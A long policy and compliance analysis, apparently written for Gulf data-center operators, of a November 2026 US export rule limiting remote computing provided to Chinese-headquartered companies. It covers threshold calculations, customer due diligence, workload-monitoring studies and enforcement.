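The Shanghai company's 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold by about a third. The Southeast Asian deals with known chip counts exceed it by much more. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Jakarta come to nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000-chip cluster in Malaysia would come to about 120 times if the racks hold GB200s.

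#### One Chinese customer or all of them?

Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data center in Abu Dhabi. Each uses about 3.2 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million. BIS's descriptions of the threshold do not make clear whether the operator needs a license.

When BIS introduces the control, it refers to computing provided to or for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Wiley Rein also uses the singular. But BIS writes "companies" in the rule's summary and in its explanation of the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster also uses the plural, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing for D:5 and Macau customers from the rest, which treats those customers as one group.

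The grammar is weak evidence either way, since lawyers often read a singular noun as including the plural. The word "aggregate" in the threshold doesn't help much either, because it may only mean adding up the chips.

The purpose of the rule favors counting each customer separately. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training and running advanced models, and five unrelated companies with 200 chips each cannot train one large model unless they cooperate. But a combined count is easier to enforce and harder to evade by dividing a lease among subsidiaries. Even if customers are counted separately, an operator should probably add up the chips leased to companies with the same ultimate parent.

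Until BIS answers the question, operators are safer using the combined total. An operator that wants to rely on the separate count should first ask BIS for a written advisory opinion.

#### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them operate as one system, pooling capacity, distributing work and keeping copies of the same data. Two sites that a cloud company manages as one pool of servers would probably qualify, but internet connections alone would not seem to be enough.

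If the Shanghai company rented 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi and 500 in Dubai, each site would have 7.9 million TPP. An operator that ran the two sites as one pool would have to add the two figures together and would need a license.

This test could matter more in the UAE than in most places if the 5-gigawatt campus becomes a network of dispersed sites. Spreading the chips across sites would not give each site its own allowance if the sites still worked as one system.

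### Commercial recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the product or video to show a user next. BIS gives the systems of online retailers and social media companies as examples. It says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The exemption could be very large. ByteDance and Alibaba both depend on recommendations for much of their business, and BIS's summary mentions no limit on how many chips an exempt system may use. A tenant could in principle run a recommender on 10,000 GB300s in Riyadh without a license under this rule.

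But the same chips can train a language model, and a tenant with a bare-metal lease can switch them to that work in an afternoon, perhaps without the operator noticing. Many companies also build language models into their recommenders to read product descriptions or summarize reviews, and it is unclear how much of that work the exemption covers. It is also unclear from BIS's summary whether exempt computing counts toward the 12 million TPP of a tenant that does both kinds of work. An operator that relies on the exemption needs at least a contract that limits what particular servers can be used for, and a way to verify compliance.

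### What a tenant could train below the threshold

A customer with 300 GB200s, the most that the threshold allows, could still train a substantial model. In 16-bit arithmetic, each chip performs up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the number of operations is:

300 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × utilization ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ × utilization

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips sustain in practice. The tenant gets about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 20 percent utilization and about 2.3 × 10²⁴ at 40 percent.

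In three months, the tenant could do roughly 35 to 70 percent of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, which a GB200 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. That would double the estimate if utilization stayed the same, but utilization usually falls at lower precision. Based on its published training time, DeepSeek seems to have sustained only about 17 percent of its chips' peak 8-bit speed. At that utilization, 300 GB200s would need about five months to repeat the whole training run.

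DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. They had a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule would therefore have covered that cluster had it been in the Gulf, but not one below the threshold that did the same work more slowly.

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest openly available models when it came out, but it is two years old and far behind the best models of late 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take 300 GB200s more than ten years even at 40 percent utilization. The November 2026 rule's threshold therefore seems low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. A site below the threshold could still run experiments, fine-tune existing models and serve finished models to many users.

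### Changes of use and the February deadline

The control covers how chips are used, so an operator can become subject to it without receiving new chips. If a data center starts to provide significant computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. Morrison Foerster adds that this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original export, such as an operator that bought its servers secondhand in Riyadh.

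Operators should apply the tests to every new lease and repeat them whenever a customer's owner, capacity or stated purpose changes, since these changes are easier to overlook. A Chinese tenant might add servers to a small lease or switch from recommendations to a language model. An Emirati tenant could become a Chinese one mid-lease if a company in Hangzhou bought it.

Services that were already above the threshold before November 19, 2026 can continue without a license for 90 days, through February 17, 2027. To continue after that, the data center needs a license, not just a pending application. BIS's general rules allow up to 90 days to resolve an application, and some delays do not count toward that limit. An operator that had not applied by early December, with 74 days left, could not be sure of an answer in time.

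The grace period does not cover later increases in computing. A data center that rented 500 H100s to its only Chinese customer in October and doubled the number in January would need a license before the increase, because it was not providing significant computing when BIS published the rule.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reassured "bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. That reassurance is unlikely to protect an operator that keeps serving a large Chinese tenant without a license after February.

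Shipments have a shorter grace period. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying goods that were already on the way, which would expire around December 19, 2026. The rule's 90-day period applies to data centers with existing services, although Johnson applies it to pending chip sales.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule creates no presumption of approval or refusal. An Emirati or Saudi operator can apply for a transfer license without an American partner.

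The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but comments do not suspend the rule. Johnson notes that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the comment period ends. Companies can mark a submission as confidential and file a separate public version, so a Gulf operator could explain how the threshold affects its Chinese tenants without publicly naming them. The comment period ends only four weeks before the February deadline, so operators cannot count on BIS clarifying the rule by then.

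BIS's informal answers about this rule are less reliable than usual because BIS did not write it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Normally BIS drafts chip rules and the others comment, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, read the announcement as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". BIS staff who answer questions about an unclear phrase may not know what Treasury and the National Security Council meant by it, which is another reason to get an answer in writing.

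### An Abu Dhabi operator with license-free chips

Suppose BIS added Liwa Cloud, an invented operator, to the UAE rule's list of approved recipients in the fall of 2026, and Liwa then received 20 racks of GB300s without a license. It leases one rack to a game developer in Beijing. In January 2027, the Dubai subsidiary of a Shenzhen online retailer asks to lease two more.

Liwa's approved status does not exempt it from the remote access rule. In the UAE rule published in the Federal Register, BIS notes that approval "does not overcome" the end-use and end-user license requirements in part 744 of the EAR. BIS wrote this in July, before section 744.24 existed, but the statement covers all of part 744. The UAE rule lets Liwa receive the racks without a license, while the remote access rule limits how much of their computing it can sell to Chinese companies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing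 Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) also advised companies to continue full end-use reviews of license-free shipments. The same limit applies to the American companies on the list when they rent out their own chips in the UAE.

The chips are covered, Liwa knows who is asking to use them, and the retailer's parent is in Shenzhen. The remaining condition is the amount of computing. The retailer's two racks come to 8.64 million TPP and the game developer's one rack to 4.32 million. Liwa needs no license if BIS counts each customer separately, but if BIS counts them together, the total is 12.96 million and Liwa needs a license before it hands over the second rack.

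The answer might depend on the retailer's plans. If it uses both racks only to rank products for shoppers, the exemption should apply, leaving only the game developer's rack, which is far below the threshold. If it uses one rack for rankings and the other for a customer service chatbot, the second rack might not be exempt, because a chatbot is not obviously a recommender. Without that exemption, Liwa would have two racks of ordinary computing for Chinese customers, the chatbot rack and the game developer's, totaling 8.64 million TPP, provided that BIS does not also count the rack used for rankings.

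Liwa could avoid these questions by offering the retailer one rack. If Liwa wants the larger contract, it should apply for a license or get BIS's interpretation of the threshold in writing.

The answer would be different if Liwa ordered many new racks specifically for the retailer's chatbot. A supplier that knew of the plan would need a license to ship them once the retailer's computing exceeded the threshold, even though Liwa is on the approved list.

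### A Saudi operator with licensed chips

Najd Compute, also invented, received 2,000 H100s in Riyadh in 2025 under an individual license. Since June 2026 it has leased 100 servers, or 800 chips, to an AI developer in Beijing that is training a language model.

A reviewer should start with the 2025 license. If its conditions exclude Chinese-headquartered users, the lease was a violation from the first day, and neither the threshold nor the 90-day period changes that. If Najd told BIS that its customers would be Saudi hospitals, the lease may have been a violation even without an explicit exclusion.

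Suppose the license does not address the point and Najd described its business accurately. The lease totals about 12.7 million TPP, roughly 6 percent above the threshold, so Najd needs a license. Because the lease began before the rule, Najd has until February 17, 2027 to obtain one.

Najd could also take back six servers. The remaining 94 would total 11.9 million TPP, and a 90-day training run would take about six days longer. This would be a lawful way to comply only if the developer's total computing power actually fell. If Najd leased the six servers to the developer's affiliate under another name, the total would not change, and the EAR separately prohibit transactions meant to evade a license requirement.

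Najd would also have to consider its other sites. If it ran 60 H100s for a second Chinese company in Jeddah and managed its chips in both cities as one pool, the combined total would be back at about 12.9 million TPP. Najd might then need a license even after shrinking the Beijing developer's lease.

In practice, Najd differs from Liwa mainly in how it gets more chips. Najd's supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, whoever will use them, so BIS can ask about Chinese tenants each time it applies. In the UAE, approved recipients can receive chips without this review, so BIS may learn of a large Chinese tenant only if the operator applies for a license or someone reports it.

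### Why no Gulf state is on the list of five

The rule also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason. This requirement controls shipments and is separate from section 744.24, though some coverage conflates the two.

Adding the Gulf states to the list would have changed little, because Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:4 and already faced a license requirement. The five countries on the list were not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so BIS had not been enforcing a license requirement on most of their chip purchases since it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The Gulf states' absence from the list therefore does not mean that BIS considers them safer.

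The UAE left D:4 in July, but BIS kept the license requirement there for unlisted recipients of the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce a worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS describes its new shipment controls as an addition to "current license requirements", which suggests that it meant to keep the requirement for the UAE. Anyone shipping to an unlisted Emirati company should still check the current wording of section 742.6(a)(6)(iii).

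Known deals partly explain the choice of countries. According to TechSpot, the rule mainly aims to stop companies such as Megaspeed from selling Southeast Asian computing to Chinese technology companies. That explains the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia better than that of Thailand, and it does not explain Brazil. BIS's summary gives no separate reason for each country. There has been no comparable case in the Gulf, where the license requirement since 2023 also gave the US government more say over who received chips.

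American companies can now ship chips to the five countries more easily than to most of the Gulf, because they don't need a license if they meet reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. A US cloud company can therefore send GB300s to its own data center in Malaysia without a license but still needs one to send them to Riyadh. Section 744.24 applies to the computing it sells in either place.

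The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Adding Saudi Arabia would be largely symbolic, at least while it remains in D:4.

### What stays outside the rule or unclear

The rule's largest gap is for rentals below the threshold. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position that remote computing is not an export, but does not entirely overturn it. These rentals therefore remain about as lawful as before.

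Because TPP ignores time, a customer could also keep 300 GB200s for three years and do 12 times as much work as in three months. A customer that leased four racks of GB200s from each of three unconnected companies in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha would have 864 chips, and each operator would see only a third of them. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one model on all the chips, but the customer could run three smaller jobs with little difficulty.

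It is not clear how an operator should measure Chinese customers' use of a shared cloud. Together they might use 900 H100s at noon and 200 at midnight. The noon figure seems more natural because TPP measures speed, but an operator could argue for the average. A dedicated lease avoids the problem because the contract specifies the number of servers.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the use of finished models. If a Gulf company runs a language model on its own chips and sells the answers to a Chinese company through an API, the Chinese company gets the results of the computing but has no control over the machines. "Indirect access" might include this. The rule is about running advanced models as well as training them, which supports the broader reading, but a company that buys answers would not normally say it had rented computing power.

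If Alibaba Cloud rented chips from a Gulf operator to serve Emirati banks, the final users would be local, but the operator would be providing the computing to a Chinese-headquartered company. Under BIS's wording, the operator would need a license for computing above the threshold.

Data centers in the United States also appear to fall outside the rule. BIS tied the control to exports, reexports and in-country transfers involving "overseas data centers", so a chip that stays in Texas would not trigger it. A Chinese company that could no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi might therefore still rent them from an American cloud provider's data center in the United States, unless another rule or the provider's own policy prevented it. Congress would have to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act for the Commerce Department to control remote access itself.

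### Penalties for operators and countries

An operator that ignores the requirement faces the usual penalties under the EAR. The maximum civil fine for each violation is several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In a rental, the maximum could vary greatly depending on which transaction BIS uses. It would be about $8.6 million based on the Shanghai company's three-month lease, worth around $4.3 million at $2 per chip per hour, but about $62 million based on the purchase of the 125 servers, which would cost about $31 million. Deliberate violations can also bring criminal charges.

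The rule goes further by threatening governments. The Commerce Department will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion", and BIS lists consequences that it will consider for them:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

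These are options, and BIS does not commit to any of them. Its summary also does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. A government might do so by ignoring a US request to investigate, or by having no law that requires its data centers to follow section 744.24.

The UAE has more to lose than its neighbors from a change in status. BIS moved it to the favored group A:5 only in July 2026 and could move it back. Saudi Arabia is not in that group, so import restrictions and slower approvals are more serious threats to it.

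The largest operators' close ties to their governments add to the risk. If G42 or Humain knowingly served a large Chinese tenant without a license, its government would have trouble convincing Washington that it had not tolerated the evasion.

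## Checking who a customer is and what it runs

Most cases under the remote access rule depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters and how much computing the customer gets. An operator can count the chips it rents out, but it has to investigate to find the parent's headquarters, and much of the evidence comes from the customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, but its summary of the rule does not list sufficient steps. An earlier BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), has procedures for companies that make and package chips, not for those that rent them out. Operators can borrow more from banks, which verify their customers' identity to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023) adapted the banks' checks to companies that sell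 computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

Suppose Marsa Vision, an invented company registered in Dubai eight months ago, asks to rent 125 H100 servers from an Abu Dhabi operator for two years. The company says it makes software that inspects oil pipelines.

### Checks before signing

The operator first checks the company that will sign the contract. Egan and Heim suggest collecting its name, legal form and proof of incorporation. The operator can accept copies from the customer or order them from the company registry. Ordering them requires a fee and may take a few days, but it makes forgery much harder. The operator then checks the company and its directors against US sanctions lists and the Entity List.

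Operators often mistake a clean result for an approval. Marsa is eight months old, so nobody has had a reason to put it on a list. Its age is a warning sign, and so would be an address that belongs to a company-formation agent or a late request to sign in another company's name.

#### Tracing the owners

Next the operator has to decide how far up the chain of ownership to check. Banks commonly look for people who own at least 25 percent, but that is not enough for the headquarters test, which depends on the company at the top. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, calls for rigorous checks on end users. A review of monitoring methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proposes that providers verify the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), key personnel and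 stated purpose.

An operator needs to know where a customer is headquartered, but registries record where a company is incorporated, not where its managers work. An operator can therefore trace every shareholder correctly and still get the headquarters wrong. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and a check that ended with the registry there would miss its headquarters in Hangzhou. Better evidence includes where the senior executives work, the payroll and the address in the audited accounts.

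Ownership percentages can understate control, too. If a Hangzhou company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of Marsa, the Hangzhou company's indirect stake in Marsa is only 36 percent, but it has a majority at both levels and can normally appoint the people who run Marsa. Control can also come from a loan or a management contract, which a share register does not show.

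Tracing an ownership chain through three or four countries can take weeks and require local lawyers, and the customer may meanwhile sign with a competitor that asks fewer questions. An operator could reserve the full search for leases that might approach the 12 million TPP threshold. It is a sign of trouble if the chain ends with a hired director or a trust whose beneficiaries the customer will not name. A sale of the majority stake shortly before the application also needs an explanation.

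#### Who pays and who logs in

The simplest payment rule is to accept money only from an account in the tenant's own name. This will annoy some honest customers, since investors and parent companies often pay a young firm's bills. The alternative is to accept other payers and run the same ownership check on each. The source of a deposit can reveal more than the name on the lease. For example, Alibaba's subsidiary reportedly financed the Megaspeed unit that ordered servers in Malaysia.

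The finance department usually sees who paid, and the compliance staff see who owns the tenant. Unless someone compares the two, nobody will question a deposit from an unrelated company in Hong Kong.

The operator should also ask for a list of the people who will administer the servers and their employers. If any of them work for a Shanghai company, that would be a strong reason to doubt that Marsa is renting for itself. If the administrators change soon after the contract starts, the operator should repeat the check.

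#### Whether the request makes sense

At $2 per chip per hour, Marsa's 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year. If its revenue is $1 million, someone else must be paying most of that. It could be investors, since many legitimate AI start-ups spend far more on computing than they earn, so the operator should also compare the cost with the money a customer has raised.

Customers have a harder time explaining away a technical mismatch between the work they describe and the chips they request. Suppose Marsa says it will train a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of inspection data. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would finish in about three hours. Even a hundred such runs would take only about 12 days, and Marsa wants the chips for two years.

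This check requires an engineer who can question the customer's plan, and many sales teams do not have one. Egan and Heim's warning signs include a request for much more computing than developers typically use for the most advanced models. This sign would not identify Marsa, whose 1,000 chips are a small cluster by 2026 standards. An operator applying the US threshold has to ask what this particular customer needs.

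### Resale and audit terms

Some tenants, such as Nebius, rent chips to resell access to them. The operator can forbid resale, allow it only to customers it has approved, or leave the screening to the reseller. If it forbids resale, it loses a lot of business. Leaving the screening to the reseller costs nothing at first, but the operator still risks liability if it should have known that the final customers were Chinese.

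Resellers have a fair reason to keep their customer lists private, since the operator may be a competitor. An independent auditor could examine the list and tell the operator only which customers are headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau and how much computing each one uses. The operator needs the amounts as well as the names because six Chinese customers with 150 H100s each would together exceed 12 million TPP, and only the reseller can add them up. Renting a large cluster to a reseller that will neither name its users nor let an auditor see them is risky.

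Many contracts forbid a tenant to break export law but give the operator no way to check whether the tenant has complied. Useful terms would require notice of any change in ownership, permit an audit and monitoring equipment on the tenant's racks, and let the operator suspend service and give records to BIS. Tenants will want limits on these powers, especially on who may see the records.

### What an operator can see without reading customer data

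Cloud providers already measure much of their customers' computing use for billing. Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these records would probably let providers distinguish large training runs from large-scale use of finished models, and calculate how much computing each used. They recommend collecting only high-level information to protect customers' privacy and trade secrets.

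An operator can learn the following without opening a file.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The TPP available to the tenant | What the chips are doing |
| Length of use | The most computing the tenant could have done | Whether it went into one model or many experiments |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Which model they are training, and for whom |
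| Network traffic | Large transfers in or out, and how much the servers exchange with one another | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
| Account locations | Where users appear to connect from | Where they really are, and who employs them |

The first two signals set a firm limit on how much computation a tenant could have done. In 90 days at full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a tenant later publishes a model that took 50 times as many operations to train, the tenant must have done most of the training elsewhere.

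Network traffic can suggest what a customer is running, but it often doesn't prove it. Training produces heavy traffic between servers, which the operator's network equipment can measure, while a service that answers users' questions sends out many small responses. But very large finished models also run across several servers and generate traffic between them. A customer can also bring its training data on hard drives, as the engineers in Kuala Lumpur did, and a transfer of the Shanghai company's 140 gigabytes of weights could look like an ordinary backup.

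Login locations mainly help the operator check what the customer said. If Marsa claimed that its whole team was in Dubai, the operator would need an explanation for a steady stream of logins from Shanghai. Login locations don't prove whether a tenant is Chinese under the headquarters test, because an American company's Shanghai office would also log in from Shanghai, and a user in China can route a connection through Dubai.

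Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider numerical precision an unreliable way to tell whether a model is being trained or used. Developers once mostly trained models with more precise numbers than they used to run them, but DeepSeek, for example, did much of its training with low-precision 8-bit numbers.

An operator can apply the 12 million TPP threshold by adding up the chips available to each Chinese customer, without having to detect training. Knowing what a customer runs matters more when the customer relies on the recommender exemption, when a license limits the work it can do, or when its story is doubtful.

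### How well monitoring recognizes training

In a large training run, the chips all pause to exchange results after each round of calculation, so the whole cluster's power draw can rise and fall regularly, about once a second. Power draw is less regular when a finished model is in use, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor can detect that cycle. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and tested their classifier on 20 families of disguises, training it each time without the family it was tested on.

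In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They added 680 recordings in which they disguised training as ordinary use.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) taught a detector to recognize only the permitted work, rather than AI training, and to flag everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours on one H200 and used a small model with 168 million parameters.

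In the fourth study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single meter for a whole data center would be enough. They tested their method only on simulated power data.

| Study | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest workloads |
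| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% for the five disguises tested |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | Up to 73% of five-minute periods missed, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

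These rates are impressive for measurements that reveal nothing about the customer's data, but many alarms could still be false where undeclared training is rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's collection, more than 60 percent of the runs were training. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 jobs in a Gulf data center were undeclared training. At the published error rates, the classifier would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950 jobs. More than a third of its alarms would be false, so an alarm justifies a question to the tenant but not an immediate shutdown.

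One false alarm every 8.8 hours from a chip-level probe is tolerable for one chip, but if 1,000 chips each raised false alarms independently at that rate, the operator would get about 114 an hour. The operator could wait until many chips raised an alarm together, since a large training job uses them all at once, but Kimpson tested only a single chip.

A building-wide power meter would probably miss the Shanghai company's 125 H100 servers among other tenants' use. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw less than 1 percent of the power of a 200-megawatt site. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, by contrast, the main job drew 90 percent of the AI computing power at its peak. A meter on the tenant's own racks would work better, but other work whose power use rises and falls in a similar rhythm could still trigger the alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also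 warns that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a fast probe on each chip can tell them apart much better.

The reliability of software readings also depends on the type of lease. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. A bare-metal tenant controls both, so it might be able to falsify readings that pass through its software. An external power meter avoids this problem but requires installing and protecting extra equipment.

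The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The strongest disguise against the building-wide meter did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the model needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to learn as much. Monitoring can therefore make a hidden run slower or increase the computing it needs, even when part of the run goes undetected. None of the studies rules out a better disguise, and Kimpson did not test an opponent who adapts to the detector.

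Kimpson's method also depends on a sample that includes all of the permitted work and nothing else. If the sample omits a permitted activity, the detector may raise constant false alarms, which the operator would at least notice. But if the sample contains training, the detector can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong. The operator should therefore supervise the recording rather than accept a sample from the tenant.

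None of the four studies set out to distinguish a recommender system from a language model, which is the largest gap for the Gulf. Developers have to train both, so a monitor that correctly detects training would not show whether a Chinese retailer in Riyadh was staying within the recommender exemption. To check that, the operator would need to do something closer to inspecting the software, with the customer's consent, or offer a service in which the operator controls which programs can run.

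### Cutting off a tenant

When the evidence no longer fits what the customer has said, the operator can ask for an explanation or suspend the servers immediately. A customer suspended by mistake may claim damages, though it usually loses less work than might be expected, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy. Waiting becomes riskier once the operator has "knowledge" of a restricted use, since continuing the service may then be a violation.

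The operator can reasonably start by preserving the login, payment and power records, then refuse any additional capacity and give the tenant a short deadline to respond. If the response does not resolve the problem, the operator suspends service and considers a voluntary disclosure to BIS. It should not wipe the disks for the next customer before its lawyers have decided what it may and must keep.

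Checks on customers and their workloads often fail inside the data center company, when the person who earned the commission on the lease also decides whether an alarm is serious. The clearest signs are alarms that stay open for weeks while the company keeps billing the tenant, and repeated exceptions for the same tenant.

A customer refused by one provider can try another or divide its work among several. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that one actor may be coordinating several apparently separate cloud customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records of refusals and share information in a way that protects privacy. Core42, Humain and the American cloud providers compete for tenants in the Gulf, so they might prefer to send warnings through BIS or a neutral body.

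### Why location checks do not detect remote use

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 6,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a response from there would take at least 65 milliseconds.

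The check works well against smuggling, as long as nobody can copy or move the secret key that identifies the chip. If someone ships 100 servers from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, the servers will respond too late or not at all. A slow network can also delay a response, so an inspector would repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions.

Location checks can't detect a remote rental, because the chips stay where they should be. The Shanghai company's engineers could use all 1,000 H100s for three months while every chip passed an hourly location check. Rahman and Tajdari point out that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing. A reviewer should therefore give a Gulf operator credit for location checks when the concern is diversion of chips to China, but almost none when the concern is a Chinese tenant using them remotely.

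### BIS officers and end-use visits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks some foreign buyers by sending an officer to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks.

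There were only 12 such officers in mid-2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that number was typical of the year, each officer completed about 135 checks, or roughly one every two working days. At that pace an officer can confirm that servers exist, but tracing a tenant through a Singapore holding company to a parent company in Hangzhou takes much longer.

The number has since grown. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) identifies them as export control officers. Neither Kessler's testimony nor the annual report's summary of end-use checks shows how many work in the Gulf or how many visits they make there, so it is impossible to calculate how often they might visit a data center in Riyadh.

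Kessler, who heads BIS, described enforcement resources as "spread too thin". He was asking for money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, but Peters (2026), the bureau's head of enforcement, had told Congress much the same in February in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. Congress had by then raised BIS's 2026 budget by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

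The Gulf may be easier to cover than these figures suggest, because large AI clusters are few and hard to hide. A handful of officers could visit all of them every year. Finding a remote tenant is harder, because a rack leased to a Beijing developer looks the same as one leased to a Saudi bank. An officer who counts servers and compares serial numbers will find nothing wrong with either. The officer also needs the customer list, contracts, payment records and logins, and perhaps an engineer to interpret them. Kessler's request includes 38 more engineers and technical experts, though BIS would use them for enforcement worldwide.

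Operators also cannot count on much informal help from the Commerce Department. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the department is putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Sheppard Mullin mentions reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. A Gulf operator that is unsure about a tenant may have to either file a formal request or rely on its own judgment.

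### American operators and independent auditors

An American company that operates a Gulf data center is easier for the US government to supervise than an Emirati one. Prosecutors can demand its records in the United States, and its managers and most of its assets are within reach of US courts. The large cloud companies also have compliance departments that would take a new operator years to build.

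These American companies also have a commercial interest in serving Chinese customers. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were reportedly among the providers offering Chinese companies the use of Nvidia chips outside China, mostly lawfully at the time. When an American company manages the data center, someone is more likely to check the customer and keep records, but the company may still accept a Chinese customer. If it only leases whole servers to another cloud provider, it may also know as little about the final users as any other company that leases out servers.

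An independent auditor could check American and Gulf operators in the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect providers' screening records, usage logs and system settings. For a Gulf data center, an auditor could pick 20 leases, trace each tenant's ownership again from original documents, and compare the chips on the invoice with those drawing power. The sample should include resellers, and the auditor should choose it, because an operator could pick only leases it expects to pass.

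Audits cost money and expose trade secrets to another company. They are also less reliable if the operator hires and pays the auditor, because the auditor will want to be rehired. BIS could reduce that problem by approving the auditor and receiving the full report directly. The audits and "third-party validation" that the UAE's ambassador described might already work this way, but the public cannot tell without seeing their terms.

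### When the operator or its owner profits

Every operator loses money when it refuses a customer. At $2 per chip per hour, a two-year lease of 10,000 H100s is worth about $350 million. If a third of that is profit, an operator that refuses the lease gives up about $117 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction's value, which would be about $700 million if BIS based it on the whole lease. An operator that cared only about the expected fine would therefore be deterred only if it thought it had at least a one-in-six chance of paying the maximum. Peters told Congress that the present penalties are too low to deter violators.

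Most Gulf operators have a strong reason to refuse an obvious Chinese front company, because they risk losing access to Nvidia's chips. That risk gives them less reason to investigate a customer they merely suspect, since the lease brings in money immediately and BIS may never discover who the tenant was.

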